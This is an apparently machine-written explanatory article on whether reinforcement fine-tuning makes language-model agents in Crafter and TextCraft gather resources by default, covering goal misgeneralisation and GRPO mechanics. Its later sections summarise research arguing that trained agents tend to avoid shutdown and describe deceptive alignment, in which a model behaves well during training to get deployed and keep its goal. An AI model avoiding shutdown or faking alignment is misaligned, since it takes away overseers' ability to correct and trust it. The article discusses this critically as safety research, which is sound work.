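# Reinforcement fine-tuning of language-model agents in crafting and survival games

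## Crafting games, reinforcement fine-tuning and the question of gathering by default

In a crafting game, the player collects raw materials, turns them into tools, and uses the tools to collect materials that can't be gathered by hand. In a survival game, the player also has to eat, drink, sleep and stay out of danger. Minecraft combines the two, and researchers have built smaller games modeled on it to study language models as agents. The model reads a description of its situation, writes an action, reads the result, and continues until the game ends. An agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose its next action. For these agents, the policy is usually the language model.

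Pretraining probably gives language models some knowledge of such games, since the web has a lot of text about Minecraft. A model can write out a plan (a pickaxe needs wood, so find a tree) and then collect wood because the plan calls for it. Reinforcement fine-tuning trains the model further on its own attempts at the game and makes rewarded behaviour more likely. If collecting wood tends to lead to reward, the model will collect wood more often. It is less clear whether the model has learned to gather wood when the goal requires it, or to gather wood whether or not the goal requires it. Watching the model play games in which every goal requires wood won't show which it has learned.

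Part of the answer lies in how a game hands out reward, and the two research games Crafter and TextCraft differ on that point.

### Crafter

*Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities* (Hafner, 2021) introduced Crafter, a two-dimensional and much faster game similar to Minecraft. Each episode, or complete play of the game, takes place in a new random world of 64 by 64 cells with grassland, forests, lakes, mountains and caves, so an agent gains nothing by memorising a sequence of moves. The player sees only four cells to the west and east and three to the north and south. It must maintain four levels, which the text versions of the game list as health, food, drink and energy, each out of 9. Food, drink and energy fall over time, and the player starts to lose health once any of them reaches zero. Zombies and skeletons also reduce health, and lava kills the player immediately. The episode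 ends when health reaches zero or after 10,000 steps.

Hafner designed Crafter for agents that learn from small images. *SmartPlay* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2023), a set of games for testing language models, includes a wrapper that turns the picture into words. *BALROG* (Paglieri and colleagues, 2024), another benchmark, uses the same wrapper, and *Learning When to Plan* (2025) runs its Crafter agents through the BALROG framework. In a sample observation from *BALROG*, all the player's levels are at 9 out of 9 and the inventory is empty. Grass is one step to the west, a tree is three steps to the north-west and a cow is three steps to the west. The model replies with the name of an action, in this case "Move West".

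The player has 17 actions. It can do nothing, move in four directions, sleep, place a stone, table, furnace or plant, or make one of six tools, a pickaxe and a sword each in wood, stone and iron. The remaining action, "Do", collects a material, drinks from a lake or hits a creature, depending on what is in front of the player. There is no separate action for gathering, so to collect wood the player has to walk to a tree, face it and choose "Do". An action has no effect if the player lacks the materials for it.

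The game also has a list of 22 achievements, many of which depend on one another. The longest chain runs from wood to diamond:

1. Trees need no tool, so the player starts by collecting wood and placing a table.
2. Beside the table, more wood makes a wood pickaxe, and with it the player can mine stone and coal.
3. Wood and stone at the table make a stone pickaxe, which the player needs for iron. Stone also makes a furnace.
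4. Near both table and furnace, the player combines wood, coal and iron into an iron pickaxe.
5. Only the iron pickaxe will mine diamond.

Five practised humans played 100 recorded games for Hafner. They collected wood in all of them, iron in 53 and a diamond in 12.

An agent that needs one table and one pickaxe also has to know how much wood they require. According to Wu and colleagues, a table requires 2 wood and a furnace 8 stone. Hafner's paper gives no quantities, and neither did the manual that Wu and colleagues drew from it for their agents, so the agents had to find out by trying. This makes it harder to judge whether an agent gathers too much. Collecting a few spare pieces of wood is reasonable for an agent that does not know how many a table needs, and an observer should not take the surplus for a habit.

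Hafner's reward has two parts. The agent receives +1 the first time in an episode that it unlocks each achievement, an arrangement known as an achievement reward. It also loses 0.1 for every health point lost and gains 0.1 for every point recovered. If the player starts with 9 health points, the losses and recoveries cancel except for the net change, and the total for an episode comes to

R = A − 0.1 × (9 − h),

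where A is the number of different achievements unlocked and h is the health left at the end. An agent that unlocks six achievements and then dies ends with 5.1. Death carries no further penalty. The health term can never outweigh a single achievement over a whole episode, though it does give the agent feedback at moments when no achievement is near.

Studies of Crafter often report a score in addition to the reward. Hafner takes the percentage of episodes in which the agent unlocked each achievement, s₁ to s₂₂, and combines them as a geometric mean: S = exp((1/22) × Σ ln(1 + sᵢ)) − 1. This gives rare achievements a lot of weight. Going from 0% to 1% on diamonds raises the sum by about thirteen times as much as going from 90% to 95% on wood. Agents are trained on the reward, not the score, so an agent can do well on the reward while repeating easy achievements from episode to episode and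 neglecting the hard ones.

### TextCraft

TextCraft is a crafting game with no map, monsters or hunger. Prasad, Koller and colleagues introduced it in *ADaPT* (2023), a paper about a prompting method in which a model breaks a task into smaller ones when it fails at the whole. They converted each crafting-table recipe in Minecraft 1.16.5 into a line of text, such as "craft 4 sticks using 2 planks". At the start of a task, the agent receives a target item and a list of all the recipes needed to make it, plus up to ten distractors.

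The agent has three commands. With "craft" it applies a recipe, with "inventory" it checks what it holds, and with "get" it takes a raw material from the environment. Any item without a recipe counts as raw, and the agent can take several at once, so "get 4 diamond" is a valid command. In Crafter, getting a diamond required a long chain of tools, and human experts mostly failed to do it. Here it takes one command, and the agent's difficulty is working out what to get and in what order to craft. It has no list of obtainable items and must infer them from the recipes. Some recipes name only a category, such as planks, and the agent has to choose a specific item, such as oak planks.

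Researchers grade the tasks by the depth of the crafting tree, which is the number of layers of recipes between the raw materials and the target. A beehive has depth 2 because it needs planks and honeycomb, and the planks must themselves be crafted. Prasad and colleagues tested on depths 2 to 4. *AgentGym-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a framework for training language-model agents by reward, uses depths 1 to 4.

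The agent receives an outcome reward of 1, given only when the target enters its inventory. Prasad and colleagues describe no limit on "get" and no penalty for using it. The training set-up of Xi and colleagues penalizes a needless "get" indirectly, because it uses up one of the 20 turns allowed for each task. This may matter on a deep task, but it hardly can on one that takes four commands.

### Gathering as an end and as a means

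Seven of Crafter's 22 achievements are for collecting resources: wood, saplings, stone, coal, iron, diamond and drink. An agent therefore earns reward for gathering before it has made anything, but only the first time it collects each resource in an episode. A second piece of wood earns no reward in itself and is useful only if the agent goes on to build something.

The reward for that first piece is easy to get. Hafner ran an agent that chose its actions at random, and it collected a sapling in 50.2% of episodes and wood in 24.4%. It placed a table in 4.4% and made a wood pickaxe in 0.3%. An agent with no plan therefore gets reward for gathering fairly often but rarely for crafting. If a trained model walks straight to the nearest tree, it may only be repeating behaviour that was rewarded, so this alone doesn't show that planning has become a habit.

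TextCraft gives no reward for collecting a log or a diamond. If a model's tendency to gather grows during training there, it must be because gathering preceded success, which makes the game the cleaner test of whether a means can become a default. However, success rates in TextCraft don't reveal such a habit. Suppose a trained model always gets logs first, even for a target that contains no wood. It would waste a turn, then craft the target and collect the full reward of 1, so its success rate could still be 100%. In Crafter, the same habit at least uses up time while food and drink run down. To find the habit in TextCraft, a researcher has to count the unnecessary "get" commands.

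### Three ways to get a model to play

The method that takes the least effort is to use a prompted planner, a language model that plays from instructions in its prompt, with no training in the game. The *BALROG* prompt for Crafter lists the actions and the 22 achievements and sets the goal of getting as far as possible by completing all of them. The model's weights don't change, so its behavior comes from earlier training and the text it is given. Gathering is explicitly planned when the model writes out why it needs a material and then collects it.

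Supervised fine-tuning changes a model's weights so that it reproduces recorded examples of good play, step by step. This can teach the model to gather in the right places. Whether it also teaches the reason for gathering must depend on the records, since a transcript of actions alone may show a player collecting wood but omits the reasoning that the wood is needed for a pickaxe.

In reinforcement fine-tuning, the model produces its own training examples. It plays a task from beginning to end, which is one attempt (also called a rollout or trajectory), and receives a reward. The training program then calculates the advantage of the attempt or of its individual actions, meaning how much better or worse they did than expected. It uses a policy-gradient formula to make behaviour with a positive advantage more likely and behaviour with a negative advantage less likely. Two such methods recur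 in the work on games.

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) limits the size of each update, so one batch of attempts cannot move the policy far. It usually estimates the advantage with a second model trained to predict how much reward is still to come.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) has the policy try the same task several times, eight in the TextCraft runs of Xi and colleagues, and uses the group's mean reward as the baseline, so it needs no second model. Training makes attempts that score above the mean more likely and those that score below it less likely, with the same kind of limit on each update.

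### Goal misgeneralisation

An agent can learn from a correct reward and still pursue a different goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) explain that when a model learns from examples, two different functions can perform equally well in every training situation but behave differently in a new one. Since the training data fit both, which one the model learns depends on its built-in biases and on chance, such as its random starting weights.

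In goal misgeneralisation, as Shah and colleagues define it, an agent in a new situation keeps the capabilities that the intended goal requires, but its behaviour fits some other goal instead. An agent that simply breaks down does not meet this definition. When they turned one agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the edge of the map, and they class that as a capability failure. The definition concerns only behaviour and does not imply that the agent represents a goal internally or wants anything.

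One of their experiments bears closely on the question about wood. A small agent, not a language model, moves around a grid where apples give +1 and colliding with a monster gives −1. It can also pick up shields, which give no reward but destroy a monster on contact. A good player collects shields while monsters are present and apples once they are gone. Shah and colleagues trained an agent on episodes of 25 steps, during which monsters are nearly always present, and then let it play for 200 steps. In the longer episodes it often destroyed all the monsters, then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples even though shields were no longer useful. The effect was partial, since the agent's behaviour fell between always preferring shields and preferring them only in danger. It also went away with more varied training. Agents trained on episodes of 100 steps, which included stretches without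 monsters, behaved almost exactly like agents trained on the full 200.

The experiment shows that gathering can persist in this way, but how far the result applies to language models is uncertain. The grid agent had to learn what shields were for from rewards alone, whereas a language model is given its goal in words and may know what a pickaxe is made of before fine-tuning begins.

### The two rival outcomes

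Reinforcement fine-tuning on crafting games could teach a model to gather in either of two ways. In goal-conditional gathering, the model collects a material only when its current goal requires it. In a reinforced default, reward has made the model likely to collect the material whatever its goal. If π(gather | s, g) is the probability that the model gathers in situation s under goal g, it is high only for goals that need the material in the first case and for all goals in the second.

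In a hypothetical example, a model is trained in a Crafter-like game where the prompt names one goal at a time. The player has an empty inventory and stands next to a tree, with a lake a few steps to the east.

| Goal in the prompt | Goal-conditional gathering | Reinforced default |
|---|---|---|
| Make a wood pickaxe (in training) | Collects wood | Collects wood |
| Make a stone sword (in training) | Collects wood | Collects wood |
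| Drink from the lake (new) | Walks to the lake | Collects wood, then walks to the lake |

As long as training contains only goals like the pickaxe and the sword, the two policies take the same actions and earn the same reward, so further training on those goals does not favour either one. They act differently when the goal is to reach the lake. A real model may not match either policy exactly. The shield collector did not, and another model might chop one piece of wood on the way to the lake when it would have chopped five during training.

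A model's written reasoning does not settle whether it gathers by default. A practised model may stop writing plans and still collect wood only when it needs wood. It may also write a fluent plan for collecting wood that the goal never required. The rival outcomes differ only in whether the model's gathering depends on the goal, which is separate from whether the model explains it.

Gathering under the wrong goal also doesn't prove that reward was the cause. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten example dialogues in which a computer evaluates an expression after asking the user for the values of two unknown variables. Given "6 + 2", which has no unknowns, the model asked what 6 was. It had picked up the habit of asking from its prompt, without any reward. Similarly, a language model that chops wood on its way to the lake after fine-tuning may have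 done so before, so it also has to be tested on the changed goal before fine-tuning.

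## What a reward update can and cannot reinforce

Reinforcement learning updates a language model using only the text of its attempts and the rewards they earned. The model's reasons for gathering resources affect an update only if they change the text or the rewards. Whether planned gathering can become a default therefore depends on which text the update makes more likely, and in which situations.

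### The update for one attempt

Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, trained language models in five environments, TextCraft among them, and give the basic policy-gradient formula for an agent that acts over several turns. With the task instruction written into every term, it is

∇J(θ) = E[ R(τ) × Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | u, sₜ) ].

- θ stands for the model's weights, the numbers that training changes.
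- u is the task instruction, for instance to craft sticks.
- sₜ is everything the model has written and the game has answered before turn t.
- aₜ is what the model writes in turn t, which includes both its reasoning and its command.
- π(aₜ | u, sₜ) is the probability that the model writes exactly that text at that point.
- τ is the whole attempt: the instruction, the model's turns and the game's replies.
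- R(τ) is the reward at the end of the attempt. In TextCraft it is 1 or 0.
- J(θ) is the average reward the model earns with its present weights, and E is an average over the attempts it would make with them.
- ∇ marks the direction in which to change the weights so that a quantity rises fastest.

The program then takes a small step in that direction, θ_new = θ_old + α∇J(θ), where α is the learning rate.

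The reward multiplies the whole sum, so it scales the log-probability of every turn by the same number. A turn's log-probability is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens (the word fragments a model writes one at a time), so the same number scales every token's log-probability too. Suppose a model writes that to make sticks it needs planks, and therefore a log. It then takes a log, crafts planks and crafts the sticks. The reward for success makes the plan and all three commands more likely. If the model also took a diamond on the way, or gave a mistaken explanation before a correct command, the reward reinforces that text by the same factor.

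The formula gives very noisy estimates, so in practice training programs replace R(τ) with an advantage. GRPO still assigns one advantage to the whole attempt, and Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) note in *Exploration vs Exploitation* that it is the same for every token. *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents* (2026), which studies agents that operate graphical interfaces, points out that useful and redundant actions in an attempt therefore receive the same learning signal. PPO can improve on this because its value-predicting model allows different turns to have different advantages. If that model predicted success accurately, collecting an unneeded log would not change its prediction, so that action's advantage would be near zero.

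### Four attempts at the same task

GRPO compares each attempt's reward with the mean for its group. If a model tries to craft sticks four times, succeeding twice and running out of turns twice, the mean reward is 0.5, so each success has an advantage of +0.5 and each failure −0.5.

| Attempt | Reward | Advantage | First command, case A | First command, case B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | +0.5 | Gets a log | Gets a log |
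| 2 | 1 | +0.5 | Gets a log | Gets a log |
| 3 | 0 | −0.5 | Gets a log | Gets a log |
| 4 | 0 | −0.5 | Gets a log | Tries to craft without one |
| Net push on getting a log | | | 0 | +0.5 |
| Net push on skipping it | | | none | −0.5 |

The standard version of GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. For k successes in N attempts, this is √((k/N)(1 − k/N)), as *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows. Here it is 0.5, so dividing by it would turn the advantages into +1 and −1. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) omits this division in its variant, Dr. GRPO, and the table does the same.

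In case A, all four attempts open with the same command in the same context, so their effects on that command's probability add up to zero. Both successes needed the log, but no attempt skipped it, so the update contains no evidence about what happens when the model does. The update instead reinforces whatever the successful attempts did differently afterwards. In case B, one attempt skipped the log and failed, so the update makes gathering it more likely and skipping it less likely.

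Sullivan and Koller (2025), in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model*, prove the general rule behind both cases. When several attempts begin with the same tokens, GRPO in effect gives those tokens the mean reward of the attempts that share them. In case B, the three gathering attempts average 2/3, which is 1/6 above the group's mean, and three times 1/6 is the +0.5 in the table. When they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, with six attempts per group, at least two attempts shared an opening in 99.8% of the groups. The shared opening could be very short, however, so the figure does not mean that whole commands usually coincide.

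An achievement reward does not change case A. If Crafter gives +1 for the first piece of wood and all four attempts collect it, every reward and the group mean rise by 1, so the advantages stay the same. Under GRPO, even a direct reward for gathering wood reinforces gathering only when some attempts in the group fail to do it.

Such attempts become scarce as training goes on. With groups of eight, the size Xi and colleagues used in their 2026 runs, a model that opens by gathering 95% of the time produces at least one exception in about a third of groups. At 99%, it does so in about 8%. As the habit becomes reliable, it receives less direct reinforcement, but the model is also less likely to unlearn it because it hardly ever tries the alternative.

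Rare successes have the opposite effect. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) calculates that, with division by the standard deviation, one success among sixteen attempts has an advantage of about 3.87, compared with 1 for a success in an evenly split group. The paper splits the probability of a correct answer into a part due to reasoning and a part due to other routes, such as guessing from a few candidates. Both routes earn the same reward. If the only success in a group on a hard crafting task happened to include taking a diamond the task didn't require, the update would reinforce taking the diamond with the same large advantage. Such accidents should average out over many groups, since the diamond will also turn up in failures, but a short training run on few tasks may not contain many groups.

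### How the cancellation can fail

The pushes in case A sum to zero only if the context is identical down to the token. A model that reasons before acting will usually word its plan differently each time, so the command "get 1 oak log" follows a different context each time. The pushes then act on four related probabilities instead of one. They may largely offset each other, because the same weights produce all four probabilities, but they won't necessarily cancel completely.

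Length normalisation can break the balance even in identical contexts. The original form of GRPO divides each attempt's contribution by its length. Liu and colleagues show that this gives short successes larger updates than long ones, and long failures a milder penalty than short ones. Suppose the two successes in case A run to 100 tokens each and the two failures, which went on until the turns ran out, run to 200 each. Each token in a success gets 0.5/100 and each token in a failure gets −0.5/200, so each token of the shared gathering command gets a net push of +0.005 instead of zero. Failures in crafting games often last until the turn limit, so under this form of GRPO a shared opening would tend to gain a little from every mixed group, whether or not the task needed it. The token-level version that Sullivan and Koller assume divides by the total length of the group, which keeps the cancellation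 exact.

The practical effect of such choices is less clear. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) compared variants of the normalisation and baseline in a model with about a billion parameters, trained for 80 steps on school mathematics problems. Dr. GRPO reached accuracies of 0.529 and 0.544 in two runs, against 0.526 for the standard method, a gap no larger than the difference between the two runs. Accuracy is a coarse measure here, though, because two models can solve the same number of tasks but begin them differently.

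PPO and GRPO limit each update by clipping the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one. They stop rewarding changes that take the ratio above 1 + ε or below 1 − ε, where ε is a small number such as 0.2. On the first update from a batch, the ratio is 1 and clipping has no effect. If the program makes further updates from the same batch, the probability of the shared gathering command may drift upwards because of changes elsewhere in the network. Once its ratio passes 1 + ε, successful attempts stop raising the probability but failed ones still lower it, so their contributions no longer sum to zero. Below 1 − ε, failed attempts stop lowering it but successful ones still raise it.

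Researchers disagree about whether clipping also favours behaviour that was already likely. Clipping limits the proportional change in a token's probability, so with ε at 0.2 a token with probability 0.5 can rise to 0.6, while one at 0.01 can rise only to 0.012. Shao and colleagues conjectured that this asymmetry explains why some models improve at mathematics even when their rewards are random. Chen and colleagues derive bounds on the effect and conclude that it supplies no meaningful learning signal. They find that clipping lowers the policy's entropy, the spread of its choices, even under random rewards. On either account, a model that already gathers first most of the time might come to do so almost always, even if gathering first did not contribute to its success. Neither group studied this kind of behaviour, so this remains a conjecture for crafting agents.

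The largest gap between the sums in the table and a model's behaviour comes from shared weights. The same weights produce every token in every situation, so an update aimed at a crafting command can also change the probability of a gathering command, and an update made under one goal can change behaviour under another. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) took two snapshots of one 7-billion-parameter model, the second from slightly later in its original training, and trained both on the same stored attempts at mathematics problems with the same random rewards. When the attempts came from the earlier snapshot, that snapshot gained 0.6 percentage points on average and the later one gained 4.5. When they came from the later snapshot, the earlier one gained 2.9 points and the later one 13.7. Because the same attempts and rewards produced different results in the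 two snapshots, the sums alone cannot predict what a model will do.

In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a maths problem. Training on these inputs, again with random rewards, raised accuracy on real problems from 20.5% to 68.5% in the best of 32 runs. When they also removed the instruction, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23%. An update can therefore affect tasks the model never saw in training, and how much it does so depends on what the prompts have in common. A Crafter prompt that names a new goal shares nearly all of its text with the prompts for old goals.

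### Two policies, one reward

If every training goal needs wood, an agent that always gathers wood earns the same reward as one that gathers it only when needed. No advantage or clipping rule can distinguish the two policies, because these rules use only the attempts and their rewards, which are the same for both.

A real model may begin somewhere between the two and move towards both at once. In a toy version, let the log-odds of gathering be b + w·n, where n is 1 if the goal needs wood and 0 if it does not. Here b is the strength of an unconditional tendency to gather, and w is how strongly gathering depends on the goal. If the toy model starts with b = −3 and w = 3, it gathers 50% of the time when wood is needed and 5% when it isn't.

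When every training goal needs wood, training depends only on the sum b + w, and each update changes b and w by the same amount. By the time the sum has risen from 0 to 4, the model gathers wood 98% of the time under these goals. But b has risen from −3 to −1, so the model now gathers wood 27% of the time under goals that don't need it. No reward favoured this. It happened because putting the whole increase into w would have earned no more reward on the training goals than splitting it between b and w.

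The 27% figure depends on how strongly the model represents the need for wood. If n is 3 instead of 1 for goals that need wood, and w starts at 1 so that the initial behaviour is the same, the goal-dependent part accounts for nine-tenths of the increase, and needless gathering rises only from 5% to 7%. A language model that can already work out what a pickaxe requires may be closer to this second case, which would be a reason to expect a weaker default habit of gathering wood from it than from a small network that starts with no knowledge of the game. The toy model has two parameters and a language model has billions, so the toy model can show that a habit may spread in this way, but not how far it would spread in a language model.

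Let a share p of the training goals now need no wood. The two policies still earn the same on the rest. If needless gathering lowers the success rate on that share by L, the difference between their average rewards is

J(gather when needed) − J(always gather) = p × L.

Every target in TextCraft has to be crafted from something, so goals that do not need wood need some other material. Adding such goals is useless if L is zero, as it often will be in TextCraft. Xi and colleagues allowed 15 turns per TextCraft task in their 2026 training runs, which is enough to collect a needless log and still finish a short task. If all attempts at the task succeed, with or without the log, all the advantages are zero and the update favours neither policy. The limit at test time was 20 turns, so collecting a needless log mattered even less.

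Even where L is above zero, the difference can be small. If a fifth of the goals need no wood and a wasted turn causes one in twenty attempts at those goals to fail, the goal-sensitive policy's success rate is 0.01 higher. With eight attempts per task, the success rate varies by chance far more than that between groups, so the program would need many groups to detect the difference.

### Sources of pressure against needless gathering

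A tight turn limit raises L directly. Results from BabyAI, a grid world in which the agent follows instructions such as going to a yellow ball, show some sign of its effect. Xi and colleagues allowed 10 turns in training. Their untrained 3-billion-parameter model averaged 10.76 turns when it had 20 available, so many of its usual routes would not have fit within the training limit. After training on the easier tasks, it averaged 4.19 turns. BabyAI also rewards more than the final result, so the limit may not account for the whole reduction.

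Discounting multiplies a reward by a factor γ, slightly below 1, for every turn that passes before it arrives. The formula of Xi and colleagues has no such factor, so success on the last turn is worth as much as success on the fourth. With γ = 0.99, success after four turns would be worth 0.961 and success after five 0.951. GRPO can magnify this small difference. If all four attempts succeed but two of them waste a turn on a log, dividing by the standard deviation gives the quick attempts an advantage of +1 and the slow ones −1, the same advantages that success and failure receive in an evenly split group. Without the division, the advantages would be about +0.005 and −0.005.

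*EFRame* (2025), a paper on training models to reason, treats the same magnification as a defect. Once every answer in a group is correct, only a secondary reward for brevity determines the advantages, so correct answers are penalised for being longer. The paper's remedy is to use plain 0-or-1 rewards whenever possible. That is sensible where longer reasoning may be better, but in a crafting game it would remove one of the few signals that count against a useless log.

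A more selective remedy is to score each step. *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents* multiplies a score for each action by a score for the group of actions it belongs to, so an action earns a high reward only if the agent carries it out correctly and its group contributes to the task. An accurate critic would give a low score to collecting the unneeded log, even in a successful attempt. If the critic instead gave high scores to collecting wood whether or not the task required it, training would strengthen the habit.

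Mixed goals help most when gathering substantially lowers performance under some of them, as it did for the shield-collecting agent of Shah and colleagues once its training episodes included stretches without monsters. Two limits remain. The first is exploration, because reinforcement can strengthen only behaviour that occurs and succeeds during training. If a model never walks straight to the lake, training cannot reinforce that behaviour. The second is that a goal need not correlate perfectly with reward to be reinforced. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) observe in a note in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* that a policy may learn the goal along with narrow exceptions for the cases where it fails. For example, a model trained on wood goals and lake goals might learn to gather unless the prompt mentions a lake. It would pass every test that used lakes but still chop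 wood when told to find a cow.

### Goals compatible with training

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, state this looseness as a theorem. They suppose a trained agent has learned a goal, represented as a list of rewards, one for each state of the world. The training-compatible goal set contains every such list under which the agent's action in each training state was the best available. Training has ruled out all other goals, but the training data provides no basis for choosing among the goals in this set.

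Their theorem concerns an agent in a state it never met in training, where it can either shut down or carry on. Shutting down leads to a final state that it visits once. Carrying on gives access to other states, some of which it can return to again and again. The proof compares goals in pairs:

1. Take a compatible goal under which shutting down is best. Let V be the number of visits the agent could expect to make to some repeatable state, with later visits discounted. If the discount factor is high enough, V is greater than 1, so shutdown can be best only if its reward is higher than that of the repeatable state.
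2. Swap the two rewards. The larger one now belongs to the state that the agent can revisit, and carrying on becomes best.
3. The swap touches only states outside training, so the new goal is still compatible with everything the agent did there.
4. If there are n repeatable states of this kind, each goal that favours shutdown has n different partners that favour carrying on. At least n/(n + 1) of the goals therefore avoid shutdown, which is half for one such state and ten elevenths for ten.

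Krakovna and Kramar go from a count of goals to a prediction about agents by assuming that training picks the learned goal at random from the compatible set. They also assume that the agent learns a goal at all, that states and actions are finite, that rewards are never negative, that the discount factor is high, and that the agent cannot return from the new situation to any training state. They present these assumptions as simplifications and ask for work on how likely they are to hold.

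For a gathering habit, the definition is more useful than the theorem because it rules out the simplest worry, that the model has learned to hoard wood. The trained agent spent its wood on a table, which a hoarder would not do, so hoarding is incompatible with its training. The goal of doing only what the prompt asks is compatible. If every training goal needed wood, so is a goal that values both a first piece of wood and whatever the prompt asks for.

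The theorem does not establish which of the two is more likely. Its majority comes from the difference between a terminal state and states that the agent can revisit, and an agent that walks straight to the lake can still chop wood afterwards. If the episode ends at the first drink, drinking is more like shutdown. Even then, the argument would favour any delay, including wandering about, rather than chopping wood in particular.

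The assumptions also fit poorly. An agent given a new goal in a familiar game still passes the same trees and lakes, so training states seem to be within easy reach. Counting the prompt as part of the state avoids this problem, because every state under a new prompt is then unfamiliar. But assuming that the goal is chosen at random then means assuming that the model's reading of the new instruction has no influence on what it pursues, which is hard to believe of a language model. Pretraining and instruction-following practice presumably make the goal of doing what the prompt asks far more probable than it would be under a random choice.

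### From reinforced behaviour to a goal

A rule of thumb from Ngo and colleagues is closer to the question about wood. Other things being equal, they say, a policy is more likely to learn goals that correlate more consistently with reward. They argue that training could consistently reinforce the goal of acquiring resources, because many real-world tasks require them. Crafting games are an unusually pure case of such tasks. Image-based agents kept collecting keys when there were too few chests to open, which shows that the pattern can occur in small networks.

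As the four-attempt example suggests, a tendency receives direct reinforcement only if strengthening it slightly would raise the average reward. When a model needs wood in every attempt but gathers it in only half, any change that makes gathering more likely raises that average, whether it is a general tendency to collect resources or a correct reading of the recipe. Once the model gathers wood every time, strengthening either one brings no further reward, so neither is directly reinforced, even though both can still correlate perfectly with success. If a default arises, most of it should therefore form early, while the model is still unreliable at gathering, and later training on the same goals would mainly leave it in place.

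Ngo and colleagues also make the stronger claim that training would reinforce goals that motivate power-seeking, meaning the pursuit of influence, resources and continued operation as means to almost any end. This claim rests on a different mechanism, deceptive alignment. A model with a long-term goal of its own realises that it is in training and behaves well, because high reward makes people more likely to trust and deploy it and makes training less likely to change its goal. The good behaviour earns reward, and the update strengthens the goal that produced it. This requires a model that knows about its own training and plans beyond the current episode. An agent can take one log too many in a 15-turn task without doing either, so the presence or absence of a gathering habit would be only weak evidence about this part of the argument.

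One reply to arguments of this kind is that reward shapes behaviour without itself becoming the agent's goal. Krakovna and Kramar acknowledge that a trained agent may not learn to optimise its training reward, citing Alexander Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). This is possible because R(τ) in the policy-gradient formula multiplies the change to the weights after the attempt is over, and it need not appear anywhere in the text the model reads. The update strengthens whatever computation produced the successful text, which might be a representation of the reward, a wish for wood, a correct reading of the recipe, or a simple association between the start of a crafting task and the word "get".

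Given this reply, the fact that reward favoured gathering does not show that the agent wants wood. The agent could still gather by default, since a learned association can trigger gathering under the wrong goal without the agent wanting anything. The reply is also consistent with Ngo and colleagues' argument about resources, which concerns goals that correlate with reward and does not require the agent to value reward itself. They count a policy as having a goal only if it consistently selects its behaviour by predicting whether that behaviour will lead to a favoured outcome. By this definition, a model that chops the tree beside it on the way to the lake has not yet shown that it has the goal of getting wood. Searching for a tree when none is in view would be stronger evidence of that goal.

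## How prompted models gather before any training in the game

Published results on prompted models provide part of the baseline needed to support any claim that reinforcement fine-tuning made a model gather by default. These models have had no training in the game, but developers usually train recent reasoning models with reinforcement learning on other tasks, such as mathematics and programming, before release.

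### Crafter scores

Early results were poor. In the 2023 *SmartPlay* benchmark, Wu and colleagues gave language models a manual for Crafter and a record of their last five steps, and had them reason step by step in writing before each action. On a scale where human players score 1, two versions of GPT-4 scored 0.26 and 0.32, and the other models scored between 0.02 and 0.07.

Prompted models have improved a lot since then. The *BALROG* leaderboard reports the percentage of Crafter's achievements that a model unlocks, averaged over several episodes. GPT-4o reached 33% when the benchmark appeared in November 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI models stumble in complex game tests, scoring low across the board*. *AutoMem* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) lists later scores from the leaderboard, and *ZeroHero* (Sorokin, Volovikova and colleagues, 2026) gives two from a snapshot of 25 November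 2026.

| Prompted model | Crafter progress | Achievements out of 22 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 16.4% | 3.6 |
| GPT-4o | 33% | 7.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 36.4% | 8.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 49.5% | 10.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 12.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 (Max) | 68.2% | 15.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra (Max) | 76.8% | 16.9 |

Wu, Zhu and colleagues list standard errors of 3 to 4.4 percentage points for four of these models, so the order of models with similar scores is uncertain. The overall rise is far too large to be chance. The bottom of the table matters most for research on fine-tuning, because academic groups mostly train models with a few billion parameters. A model of that size starts with a few achievements per episode and has a lot to learn about gathering, whereas GPT-6 Astra already gathers well enough to make advanced tools.

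The scores also limit how aimless the best models' gathering can be. Only seven achievements are for collecting resources, so at least 9.9 of GPT-6 Astra's 16.9 must come from crafting, building, fighting and staying alive. A model could still collect ten pieces of wood when it needs only four without lowering its score.

These scores also cannot show whether a model's gathering depends on its goal, because the *BALROG* prompt always sets the same goal, and that goal includes collecting wood.

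### The same model with different memory

A prompted model's gathering also depends heavily on the software around it, often called the scaffold, which controls what the model sees and remembers. Wu, Zhu and colleagues tested this in Crafter with the 32-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. With the last 16 steps in view, it made 19.6% progress. Adding written reasoning gave 17.3%, a difference well within the margin of error over ten episodes. With files for keeping notes, it reached 25%. Later training studies in Crafter found that an untrained model's play also depends on how often it stops to plan.

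They then had a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, read complete records of play and rewrite the prompts, file formats and code. Progress rose to 47.3%, with no change to the playing model's weights. In the episode they chose to represent the original version, the agent gathered wood and finished at 9%, or two achievements. With the revised scaffold, it made stone tools, built a furnace and mined iron.

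The same weights produced both episodes, so the first alone is not good evidence that the model had a fixation on wood. Across Crafter and two other games, the revisions cut the share of steps on which the agent was stuck or pacing back and forth by 32% to 65%, so much of the original trouble was probably that it lost track of where it was and what it had done. Changes to the prompts may also have improved its strategy. A test of fine-tuning must therefore use the same scaffold before and after training. Otherwise, if the notebook gets better or worse, training could seem to have removed or added a habit.

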